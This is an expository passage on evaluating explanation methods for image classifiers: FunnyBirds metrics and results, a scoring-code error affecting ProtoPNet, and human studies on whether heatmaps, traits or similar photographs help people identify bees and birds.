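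Adding up a heatmap's values over the pixels of each part favours large parts. A flat heatmap, with the same value everywhere, would rank the parts by their area in the picture. If the network also relies most on the largest parts, a flat map could do better than a random ranking without explaining anything. Hesse and colleagues did not include a flat map among the 24 combinations they tested.

### Completeness, correctness and contrastivity

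Completeness asks whether the set of important parts is large enough without being too large. Let $P_n$ be the set that the explanation marks for bird $n$, and let $R_{n,1}, R_{n,2},\dots$ be the sets of parts that are sufficient to identify its species. The controlled synthetic data check finds the sufficient set that the explanation covers best:

$$\mathrm{CSDC}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_i\frac{|P_n\cap R_{n,i}|}{|R_{n,i}|}$$

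Suppose a species is recognisable either from its beak and tail or from its wings, feet and eyes. An explanation that marks only the wings and feet covers none of the first set and two-thirds of the second, so it scores 0.67. An explanation that marks the beak and tail can score 1 even when the network uses the wings, feet and eyes.

Two further checks use the network itself. The preservation check removes every part except the marked ones and counts how often the predicted species stays the same. The deletion check removes the marked parts and counts how often it changes. With square brackets worth 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise:

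$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f(x_n^{\text{marked only}})=f(x_n)\big],\qquad \mathrm{DC}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f(x_n^{\text{marked removed}})\neq f(x_n)\big]$$

For the species above, marking the beak and tail could pass the preservation check but fail the deletion check, because the wings, feet and eyes are still enough to identify the bird.

Marking all five parts would satisfy these three tests, so a fourth, distractibility, penalises it. Let $U_n$ be the parts and background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5 per cent. Then

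$$\mathrm{D}=1-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|P_n\cap U_n|}{|U_n|},\qquad \mathrm{Completeness}=\frac12\left(\frac{\mathrm{CSDC}+\mathrm{PC}+\mathrm{DC}}{3}+\mathrm{D}\right)$$

Hesse and colleagues automatically choose the percentage at which a part counts as important, to get the best balance between D and the other three. Each method's completeness scores therefore come from its most favourable setting.

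Correctness uses the measured importances. The single-deletion score compares the explanation's ranking of the five parts with the ranking by measured importance, using Spearman's correlation $\rho_n$, and rescales the average to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{SD}=\frac12+\frac1{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n,\qquad \rho_n=1-\frac{6\sum_p d_p^2}{5(5^2-1)}$$

Here $d_p$ is the difference between a part's two ranks, and the formula for $\rho_n$ assumes no ties. Suppose the measured order is beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet, and the explanation's order is wings, beak, tail, feet, eyes. Four parts are off by one place and the tail is correctly placed, so the squared differences add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, and the score is 0.9. Random rankings score 0.5 on average, and an exactly reversed ranking scores 0. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.2.

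Contrastivity asks whether the explanation changes when the question changes. For each bird, the test picks two other species, A and B. Species A shares exactly two parts with the bird, perhaps the beak and tail, and species B shares two others, perhaps the wings and feet. The explanation of the score for A, $e_A$, should give the beak and tail more importance than the explanation for B, $e_B$, does, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet. With $I_A$ and $I_B$ for the summed importance of the parts shared with each species:

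$$\mathrm{TS}=\frac1{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\big[I_A(e_A)>I_A(e_B)\big]+\big[I_B(e_B)>I_B(e_A)\big]\Big)$$

Hesse and colleagues use only birds for which removing the beak and tail lowers the network's score for A more than removing the wings and feet does, and the reverse holds for B. Contrastivity therefore tests the model as well as the species. A body mask on a bee photograph cannot provide a similar test, because the same outline is correct for every species.

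### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues applied six general methods to three networks, added two methods designed for transformers, and tested four networks with built-in explanations. RISE, one of the general methods, repeatedly hides random areas of the picture and records the network's output. Each cell below gives completeness, correctness and contrastivity, in that order, and a dash means that the test cannot be run on that explanation.

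| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 / 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.65 / 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, signs ignored | 0.97 / 0.69 / 0.84 | 0.87 / 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.92 / 0.63 / 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
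| Gradient times input | 0.84 / 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.91 / – / – | 0.86 / – / – | 0.90 / – / – |
| Attention rollout | | | 0.81 / 0.76 / – |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | | | 0.90 / 0.74 / 0.95 |

| Network with a built-in explanation | Scores |
|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 / 0.76 / 0.99 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 / 0.69 / 0.89 |
| X-DNN | 0.91 / 0.60 / 0.87 |
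| ProtoPNet (as published in 2023) | 0.75 / 0.24 / 0.46 |

Correctness is the weak point throughout. Excluding ProtoPNet, the 20 combinations that can rank the parts average 0.65, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 with the measured order. On ResNet-50, the best general method, Integrated Gradients, reached only 0.59. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be unable to convey relative importance reliably, or that a heatmap may simplify the model too much for any ranking to match.

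The ranking of the methods also depends on the network. Grad-CAM had the highest correctness of the general methods on VGG16 but came third on ResNet-50. Its contrastivity fell from 0.93 on VGG16 to 0.48 on the transformer, about what guessing would score. RISE did better overall than gradient times input on VGG16 and the transformer, but slightly worse on ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend testing new methods on several networks.

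Ignoring the signs in Integrated Gradients slightly raised completeness on all three networks but lowered contrastivity by between 0.08 and 0.17. Hesse and colleagues suspect that negative values are important for identifying the parts that do not belong to a species.

BagNet had the best overall score. It applies a linear classifier to each small patch of the image, 33 pixels on a side, so it combines evidence from different parts of the bird in a simple way. A heatmap of separate contributions suits that kind of network. Its correctness was still only 0.76, perhaps in part because removing a wing also uncovers what is behind it.

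The overall score is an average of the three dimensions, and the published table lists a zero for every test that cannot be run on a method. LIME's overall score of about 0.3 is therefore a poor measure of its quality. Hesse and colleagues themselves doubt that a single number is enough to compare methods. But Domeniconi and colleagues judge other metrics by treating the FunnyBirds average as a measure of a heatmap's true quality, so any flaw in the average also affects their ranking of those metrics.

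### A programming error in the prototype scores

ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so its explanations appeared to rank the parts in an order closer to reversed than to random. Hesse and colleagues attributed this to prototypes that match the wrong things and cover the wrong areas. Most of the poor result came from an error in their code, as Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) report in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*.

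Opłatek and colleagues had originally objected to the boxes. ProtoPNet calculates a detailed map of how similar each area is to a prototype, and the box only approximates it. In one of their examples, the box for a single prototype covered almost the whole bird and gave the eyes an importance of 333 when the correct value was 0. They proposed adding up the similarity maps instead, which treats ProtoPNet more like the other methods. After fixing the error they ran both versions on the original ProtoPNet model:

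| Version | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, as published in 2023 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Boxes, error fixed | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Similarity maps, error fixed | 0.83 | 0.64 |

Completeness barely changes, from about 0.75 with boxes to 0.74 with similarity maps. The correctness score of 0.83 is higher than any score in the 2023 results, so the method that seemed worst at ranking parts may be the best. Knowing the right answer helps prevent wrong opinions about a model, but the scoring program can still contain mistakes.

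Prototypes have another weakness that the part scores do not measure. A "this looks like that" explanation helps people only if the two patches look alike to them. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 patches that ProtoPNet had matched with prototypes, and only 510 touched the same kind of part as the prototype. Of all the patches, 26.3 per cent touched no bird part at all, and 18.5 per cent covered four or five parts. A patch that covers most of the bird will almost always share a part with its prototype, so the count of 510 probably overstates how well the patches match. Opłatek and colleagues did not recompute these counts.

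The two findings are compatible because ProtoPNet's maps can show fairly well which parts raise the score even when the pairs of patches it presents as the reason make no sense to a viewer. In the terms used for bees, the maps would be reasonably faithful and the pairs implausible.

A prototype can also depend on areas it does not show. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) point out that changing an irrelevant area of a picture can change which prototypes respond most strongly. On a benchmark for this problem, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 per cent after such changes. Their model, which matches each patch to a fixed list of prototypes, lost 0.35 to 1.73 percentage points.

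Hesse and colleagues ran a similar check on counterfactual visual explanations, which look for the areas to swap between two pictures to turn one species into another. A sensible explanation swaps matching parts, such as a beak for a beak. When two birds in the same pose differed in a single part, the method still made an average of 1.65 swaps between areas with no part in common. The average rose to 2.75 when they differed in about four parts. Checking this on photographs would require someone to outline every part of both birds, whereas the program that draws FunnyBirds already has the location of each part.

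### Several sets of parts can be enough

Each part's importance is measured by removing it while the other four stay in place. This works reasonably well for a network that adds up separate evidence from each part, but it can be badly wrong for a network that can rely on another part when one is removed.

Most birds in FunnyBirds should be identifiable from any four of their five parts. A bird without its tail is ambiguous only if another species has the same beak, eyes, feet and wings. For 50 species drawn at random from the 2,592 possible combinations, the chance that no such species exists is about 86 per cent. For a bird without its eyes, which come in only three kinds, the chance is about 96 per cent. Training on incomplete birds makes missing parts familiar to the network, but it also teaches the network to identify species without them.

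Suppose a network adds 6 points to a species' score if it sees the right beak or the right tail, and no more if it sees both. It adds 2 points for the wings, 1 for the feet and nothing for the eyes. The table compares the fall after removing each part alone with its average contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts, which is the rule behind SHAP:

| Part | Fall when removed alone | Average contribution |
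|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0 | 3 |
| Tail | 0 | 3 |
| Wings | 2 | 2 |
| Feet | 1 | 1 |
| Eyes | 0 | 0 |

Both columns describe the network accurately. But an explanation that gave the average contributions would have a correlation of −0.23 with the falls and a correctness score of 0.39, which is worse than guessing. It would also lose points on distractibility for marking the beak and tail, since removing either one alone changes nothing. In a real network the three zeros would be small, unequal numbers, and their order would affect the score as much as the order of the large ones.

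Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They argue that an explanation should approximate a model's causal structure, which researchers can estimate by intervening. The full structure is the network itself, which is too complicated to understand, so any useful answer has to simplify. They simplify by imagining a model that processes each part individually, and they say that the real model need not work that way. They add that most explanation methods score each feature separately, so testing for combinations would not yet make sense.

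The argument justifies asking for one number per part, but both columns in the table meet that requirement, so it does not establish which number is right. The choice to remove one part at a time needs its own defence. Hesse and colleagues point out that existing deletion tests make the same assumption, which shows that the choice is conventional.

FunnyBirds could supply a better answer with little extra work. Five parts can be present or absent in 32 combinations, so drawing every version of the 500 test birds would take 16,000 images. The network was trained on birds with any number of parts missing, so none of these versions would be unlike its training data. A tester could then calculate the average contributions exactly and report a correctness score for each column. If a method did well on one column and badly on the other, the tester could tell what kind of importance it measures.

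Another option is to measure a part's effect as the rest of the picture appears. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) gradually reveals a picture and a copy with one thing changed, and records the difference in the model's output at each stage. In the example above, a missing beak would change the output while the tail was hidden, but not once the tail appeared. *DECAF* classes this response as "fragility", its term for effects that are negligible in the fully revealed picture. The term doesn't suit a useful backup, but the method would still detect the beak's effect.

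### Cartoon birds and real ones

The artificial birds have flat shading and plain surfaces. Hesse and colleagues tried using real photographs as backgrounds and adding textures to the parts, but the results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions, so they kept the simpler version. They compare their approach to a laboratory experiment, which gives up realism for control, and acknowledge that the birds do not represent all the difficulties of natural images. They recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural images, such as those in Quantus, a software package of explanation metrics.

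Natural images are needed for more than realism. FunnyBirds species differ in whole parts, while *A. bicolor* and *A. flavipes* differ in the colour of the hair on one part. Removing a beak shows that the beak mattered, but not whether the classifier used its colour or its shape. Replacing it with a beak of the same shape in another colour would show whether colour mattered, and the tests with substituted bird traits came closer to doing this. The backgrounds in FunnyBirds are also useless to a classifier by design, so a method that would fail to expose a bellflower shortcut would not score lower for it. Planted cues are better for testing whether a method exposes such shortcuts.

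### Has correctness improved since 2023?

Two papers from 2026 report new scores. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, combine heatmaps with named traits. ConEx makes one heatmap for each trait, using concept vectors similar to TCAV's, and weights it by how far the species' probability falls when the program blanks out the trait's area. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, modify Integrated Gradients. Their method, ERIG, divides each change in the output along the path among the pixels with the weights

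$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. A large $\tau$ spreads the credit evenly, and a small one concentrates it on the pixels with the steepest gradients. The aim is to stop small irregularities in the gradients from dominating the map.

Both papers used networks that Hesse and colleagues had published. These are the correctness scores:

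| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best general method in 2023 | 0.75 (Grad-CAM) | 0.59 (Integrated Gradients) | 0.79 (RISE) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.709 | 0.545 | 0.780 |
| IDGI, which weights pixels by squared gradients | 0.688 | 0.615 | 0.664 |
| ERIG | 0.698 | 0.608 | 0.766 |
| AblationCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM | not scored | 0.61 | not scored |
| ConEx | not scored | 0.64 | not scored |

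Correctness has improved only on ResNet-50, where the score rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.64. This corresponds to a rise in correlation with the measured order from 0.18 to 0.28. On VGG16 and the transformer, the best correctness scores are still those from 2023. ERIG's gains are in completeness and contrastivity. In the comparison by Myana and colleagues, it scored highest on both for all three networks, with completeness between 0.91 and 0.97 and contrastivity between 0.95 and 0.99.

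ConEx's lead comes from an uneven comparison. Elisha and colleagues gave it the five bird parts that the test would score, while Grad-CAM and the other heatmap methods were not given them. ConEx also sets its weights by blanking out each part and measuring the fall in probability, which is close to what the correctness test does when it removes a part. Even with both advantages, its correlation with the measured order was only 0.28.

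ConEx's ranking also depends on which methods it is compared with. Elisha and colleagues chose five that had done well on pixel insertion and deletion, and left out Integrated Gradients. In the 2023 results for the same network, Integrated Gradients had a completeness of 0.86 and a contrastivity of 0.98, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for ConEx. Its average over the three dimensions was 0.81, and ConEx's was 0.78. However, Grad-CAM's scores differ between the two papers, with a contrastivity of 0.78 in 2023 and 0.68 in 2026, so the methods or the tests may not have been run in quite the same way.

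Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with SmoothGrad and four methods related to Integrated Gradients. On average, ERIG came within about 1.5 per cent of the best of these on correctness, but the comparison left out Grad-CAM and RISE, which have the best scores on two of the networks. The figures for Integrated Gradients match the 2023 results to two decimal places on every test, so they probably come from that paper. A flat map would be an especially useful control for ERIG, because ERIG's weights are nearly equal where the gradients are small. ERIG's maps cannot be entirely flat, since they score above 0.5 on contrastivity and a flat map could not, but part of its correctness score could still reflect the sizes of the bird's parts.

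The differences between the top methods are also small for a test with 500 birds. When Hesse and colleagues repeated their evaluation with 2,500 birds, the correctness score of Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 shifted by 0.032, slightly more than ConEx's lead over AblationCAM. Scores for methods tested on the same birds may shift together, so the lead could be real, but neither 2026 paper reports how much its FunnyBirds scores vary.

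## Do explanations that match the answer key help people identify species?

CoProNN's trait lists matched the entomologist's answers better than those of TCAV and IBD, but a list that matches the answers may not help readers. A study with human participants can measure whether people like an explanation, whether they identify more animals correctly with it, or whether they notice when the classifier is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of *A. flavipes* as *A. bicolor*, with the explanation that the bee has fuzzy orange hair. A reader may find the explanation clear and helpful but misidentify the bee by accepting the label.

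Let $a$ be the fraction of photographs the classifier gets right, $r$ the fraction of its right suggestions that a person accepts, and $s$ the fraction of its wrong suggestions that the person replaces with the right species. The person's accuracy is then

$$ar+(1-a)s$$

With $a=0.8$, someone who accepts every suggestion is right 80 per cent of the time. Rejecting a tenth of the right suggestions lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the person has to correct 40 per cent of the wrong ones to make up for that. An explanation that makes people doubt every suggestion can therefore lower their accuracy even if they catch more mistakes.

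### What birdwatchers say they like

In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app preferred explanations that name parts of the bird, because birders teach identification the same way. A common remark about the heatmaps was "It's just highlighting the bird". One heatmap missed the white eyebrow that a marsh wren has and a house wren lacks. In *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), bird experts ranked explanations by how useful they were for telling two species apart. These rankings record the experts' opinions and don't measure how many birds anyone identified.

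People can perform poorly with explanations they rate highly. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed people four saliency maps for one picture of an animal and asked which belonged to the true class. People chose correctly 43.9 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM, the best of nine methods, and 23.7 per cent with FullGrad, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In another survey, people rated how consistently the maps highlighted the same parts of a bird, on a scale from 1 to 5. FullGrad scored highest, at 4.51, and Grad-CAM lowest, at 3.22. The surveys used different pictures and had only 20 to 25 responses each, but the reversal is large.

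### Seventy-five people and five bees

Chiaburu and colleagues tested CoProNN's explanations on 80 people, randomly divided into two groups. Both groups saw photographs of the five kinds of bee with the classifier's suggestion, and one group also saw which traits CoProNN had found. Everyone identified ten bees from a pool of 24, and two of the ten came with a wrong suggestion. For those two, the researchers chose cases in which the traits fitted the wrongly suggested species, so participants had to look at the bee itself to catch the mistake.

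| | Suggestion only (41 people) | Suggestion and traits (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number correct out of 10 | 8.05 | 8.24 |
| Standard deviation | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| Median | 8 | 9 |
| People with at least 8 correct | 63% | 79% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 29.3% | 23.5% |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the explanations improve human performance and help people to spot wrong predictions. Their published figures do not support a conclusion that firm. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

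$$\sqrt{\frac{1.64^2}{41}+\frac{1.28^2}{34}}\approx0.34$$

The gap of 0.19 correct answers is about 0.6 standard errors. If the explanations had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than half the time. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.5 fewer correct answers to 0.9 more, so a useful gain and a small loss are both plausible. Chiaburu and colleagues call the result a "trend", but even that somewhat overstates the evidence.

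The evidence on wrong suggestions is only slightly stronger. The percentages correspond to people accepting 24 of 82 wrong suggestions without the traits and 16 of 68 with them, a difference of about 0.8 standard errors. The share of people with at least 8 correct differs more, by about 1.6 standard errors. But someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the bee would also get 8 correct, so reaching that score doesn't demonstrate skill.

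Accepting wrong suggestions caused a minority of the mistakes. People without the traits made an average of 1.95 mistakes, 0.59 of them from accepting a wrong suggestion. People with the traits made an average of 1.76, 0.47 of them from accepting a wrong suggestion. In both groups, roughly 70 per cent of the mistakes happened because somebody rejected a right suggestion, or rejected a wrong one and then chose another wrong species.

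The exclusion rule adds more uncertainty. Chiaburu and colleagues excluded five people who had fewer than 4 correct answers, but do not say which groups they were in. The rule screens out careless participants, but it also removes anyone the explanations badly confused. If all five had been in the group with traits and had scored 3, that group's average would have been 7.6, below the other group's 8.05. If all five had been in the other group with the same scores, the advantage of the traits would have grown to about 0.7. A safer rule would exclude people based on something other than their score, such as a failed attention check.

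Only the group with traits answered the survey. About 59 per cent said they had not needed support to understand the explanations. Sixty-two per cent said the explanations helped them to understand causality, and the same percentage said they could use them with what they already knew. About two-thirds thought most people would learn to understand the explanations quickly. These answers suggest that the explanations were clear, but they cannot show that people identified bees better with them.

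### A larger test with three bees

The five-bee study was the pilot for a test with 1,200 people. Chiaburu et al. asked them to identify the three mining bees in three rounds of ten photographs, first alone, then with help, then alone again. Each of six groups of 200 got different help. One group saw only the classifier's suggestion, and another also saw its confidence. The other four saw both, plus an explanation. For two of these groups the explanation was traits, from either CoProNN or TCAV, and for the other two it was three similar training photographs, chosen by a different method for each group.

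Help raised accuracy in every group, but groups with explanations did not do noticeably better than groups without them. Accuracy was about the same in the last round as in the first, so the explanations apparently did not teach people to identify the bees on their own. Chiaburu et al. note that tiredness may have hidden some learning.

The groups did differ in how often they agreed with wrong suggestions:

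| Help shown | Agreement with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 47.3% |
| Suggestion and confidence | 52.3% |
| With CoProNN traits | 47.7% |
| With TCAV traits | 45.3% |
| With similar photographs (Gradient Similarity) | 63.0% |
| With similar photographs (Representer Points) | 69.1% |

The explanation groups also saw the confidence, so the fairest comparison is with the group that saw the confidence without explanations. Compared with that group, traits lowered agreement by 5 to 7 percentage points and similar photographs raised it by 11 to 17. The paper gives no margins of error, so the small benefit of traits may be noise. The harm from similar photographs is larger and appeared with both methods. A plausible cause is that a photograph of the wrong species is persuasive evidence for the wrong answer when it really does resemble the bee.

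### Letting people correct the traits

A list of traits may help more when people can change it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* with a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the species from its list of traits. If the model misses a sparrow's striped chest, the user can switch that trait on, and the model updates its prediction.

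In four groups, 342 people tried to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. One group had no help, another saw only the suggested species, a third also saw six traits, and the fourth could change the traits. As in the bee study, everyone saw ten pictures, two of them with a wrong suggestion. Bogani and colleagues excluded people for failing attention checks or repeatedly leaving the browser tab, not for low scores.

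Bogani and colleagues ran a parallel study on fraudulent emails. They conclude from both studies that such models can make people more accurate than a suggestion alone, but they found this benefit only when the task seemed difficult, the traits were easy to identify, and people actively used the controls. The last condition needs caution because people who choose to correct traits may be more careful to begin with. In the email study, the traits were matters of judgement, such as "time pressure". People averaged 81 per cent accuracy with the suggestion alone and 83 per cent with traits, whether or not they could change them.

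Letting users direct a classifier's attention can also mislead them. In an example from *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always improve human-AI team's classification accuracy* (2024), a classifier correctly identified a rufous hummingbird but changed its label to Anna's hummingbird when a user directed its attention to other parts of the picture. This change made users more likely to reject the correct answer.

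### Choosing between four explanations

Someone who already knows the birds can ignore the explanation, which makes its effect hard to measure. *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations; Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem by hiding the species names and testing mostly people who were not bird experts. It has two main tasks. In the agreement task, a person sees one explanation and judges whether the classifier's prediction is right. In the distinction task, the person sees explanations for four possible species and chooses the one for the true species, so random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time.

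Kim and colleagues ran each test with 50 people. With Grad-CAM on CUB-200 birds, people believed 72.4 per cent of the right predictions, but also 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones. In the distinction task, they chose the true species 71.2 per cent of the time when the classifier had been right and 26.4 per cent when it had been wrong. In 53.6 per cent of the wrong cases, they could still tell which species the classifier had predicted. The heatmaps therefore gave people some information about the classifier's prediction without showing them that it was wrong.

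People still valued explanations. For low-risk uses such as bird identification, they wanted, on average, a classifier without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, used versions of both tasks in a pilot study with 33 people. They compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that have built-in explanations. Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides the bird into parts and processes each part separately, so the evidence it credits to a wing comes only from the wing. PDiscoFormer's explanations are also based on parts, and ProtoViT matches patches to training images. In each task, each person did three trials per method, giving 99 answers per method.

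| Method | Distinction: true species chosen (%) | Agreement: balanced accuracy (%) | Wrong predictions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 (33 to 53) | 53.4 (44 to 63) | 40.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4 (31 to 49) | 64.6 (56 to 73) | 57.1 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4 (31 to 46) | 54.7 (45 to 65) | 44.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 (18 to 33) | 50.8 (41 to 60) | 24.0 |

The brackets show 95 per cent intervals. Balanced accuracy averages how often people accepted right predictions and how often they rejected wrong ones, so guessing gives 50 per cent. IsoPartFormer scored highest in the distinction task, but its lead over Grad-CAM (p = 0.81) and ProtoViT (p = 0.65) could easily be chance. Its lead over PDiscoFormer had a p-value of 0.02, which rises to 0.06 after a standard correction for the three comparisons. In the agreement task, Grad-CAM scored highest and was the only method whose interval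 excluded 50 per cent.

Tomczyk and colleagues also report that people anticipated IsoPartFormer's predictions most often, in 51.5 per cent of trials. But they asked people to pick the true species, and counted a success whenever that choice matched the classifier's prediction. The figure would be more convincing if they had asked people to guess the classifier's prediction.

Results for the same method also vary between studies. When the classifier was right, people using Grad-CAM chose the true species 71.2 per cent of the time in the HIVE study and 49.0 per cent in the pilot. That gap is larger than most differences between methods in the pilot. The two studies used the same bird collection but different participants and classifiers, so neither figure describes Grad-CAM in general.

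### Predicting what the classifier will say

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Colin, Fel and colleagues tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022) with 1,150 people and six saliency methods. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures without heatmaps. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that marked whatever stood out in the picture and were unrelated to the classifier.

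There were three tasks. In one, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another used leaves from two plant families, birches (Betulaceae) and Celastraceae, which the researchers chose because leaf shape does not separate them. The fine-grained task used kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. The table averages the three rounds:

| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf (%) | Leaf family (%) | Kit fox or red fox (%) |
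|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Heatmaps helped a lot when the classifier used the background, and somewhat with the leaves. No method made a significant difference for the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier used the ear's size, shape or colour. In their data, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This pattern is based on only three pairs of classes, but it is consistent with the difficulty with lookalike bees.

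A list of traits could in principle supply the missing "what". The studies with 75 and 1,200 people tested whether traits help people name the bee. They didn't test whether traits help people predict the classifier's answer, which an explanation could do without helping anyone name the bee.

### Do automatic scores predict human benefit?

Colin and colleagues also found that methods with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map fell on the object and how much confidence people had in the prediction. In the 2026 pilot, the importance that IsoPartFormer's explanations gave to each part correlated at 0.94 with the measured effect of removing it, compared with 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and 0.11 for ProtoViT. Yet people did about as well with ProtoViT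 as with IsoPartFormer, and no better than chance with PDiscoFormer.

An earlier experiment, with human faces instead of animals, had a similar result. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, showed 62 people only the pixels that a saliency method ranked highest, increasing from 5 to 60 per cent of the picture. People judged whether the face was happy or angry, and a neural network did the same with the masked pictures. People consistently did best with Guided Backpropagation, then layer-wise relevance propagation, then the plain gradient. The network's results gave no stable ranking of the methods.

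Guided Backpropagation won that test, which is a reason to be cautious about human scores too. In Kavak and Wachinger's comparison, it produced nearly the same map whatever class it was explaining. It traces edges, and edges show a smile well. Biessmann and Refiano measured how well the selected pixels helped people recognise an expression, not how well they explained the network. With only three methods, the experiment also cannot establish how closely the two kinds of score correlate in general.

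A controlled experiment suggests that an explanation's correctness matters when the differences are large enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict the answers of a simulated classifier for wavy curves. The class depended on a peak or valley in one stretch of the curve, and the researchers shifted the heatmap away from that stretch by a known amount. People's accuracy averaged 69.0 per cent when the heatmap was fully correct, 62.5 per cent when it was 85 per cent correct, 54.4 per cent when it was 70 per cent correct, and 52.5 per cent when it was 55 per cent correct. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference between the top two levels was inconclusive.

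Even with a perfect heatmap, many people still performed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern that decided the class. A correct explanation may therefore be necessary for this kind of understanding but not sufficient. The existing methods that were compared also differ in ways besides correctness, such as how cluttered their heatmaps look, and these differences could hide a benefit of correctness. Photographs complicate the comparisons further because people can often recognise the animal even when the heatmap is poor.

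### Useful maps that look wrong, and convincing ones that mislead

An entomologist might give the heatmap a low score for highlighting the bellflower instead of the bee, but the same heatmap is a reason to distrust the label wherever other bees visit bellflowers. It is also a reason for the developer to collect photographs of *A. bicolor* on other plants. The husky experiment is evidence that people can use such information. Heatmaps helped people most in that task, even though the classifier relied on snow and grass, which no zoologist would accept as traits of a wolf.

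People in the husky experiment had a chance to find the pattern because they saw 15 examples with the classifier's answers, and half the answers were wrong. A single heatmap of one bellflower would be easier to dismiss as a fault in the explanation.

An explanation can also make a wrong answer more believable. If the classifier mistakes a Forster's tern for a common tern, an explanation may correctly list features that both birds have. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), 17 users of one classifier failed to reject this mistake, more than for any other mistake it made. Baer and colleagues describe a bird identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which deliberately wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts.

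The HIVE figures are weaker evidence that explanations raise trust. People believed two-thirds of the wrong predictions with Grad-CAM, but Kim and colleagues had no group without explanations to compare them with. The species names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge. The test with 1,200 people did have comparison groups, and only the similar photographs clearly raised agreement with wrong answers. Explanations that name traits may be safer because readers can check them. If an explanation mentions a shiny brown abdomen but the photograph shows an all-orange bee, anyone can see the mistake, as long as the abdomen is visible.
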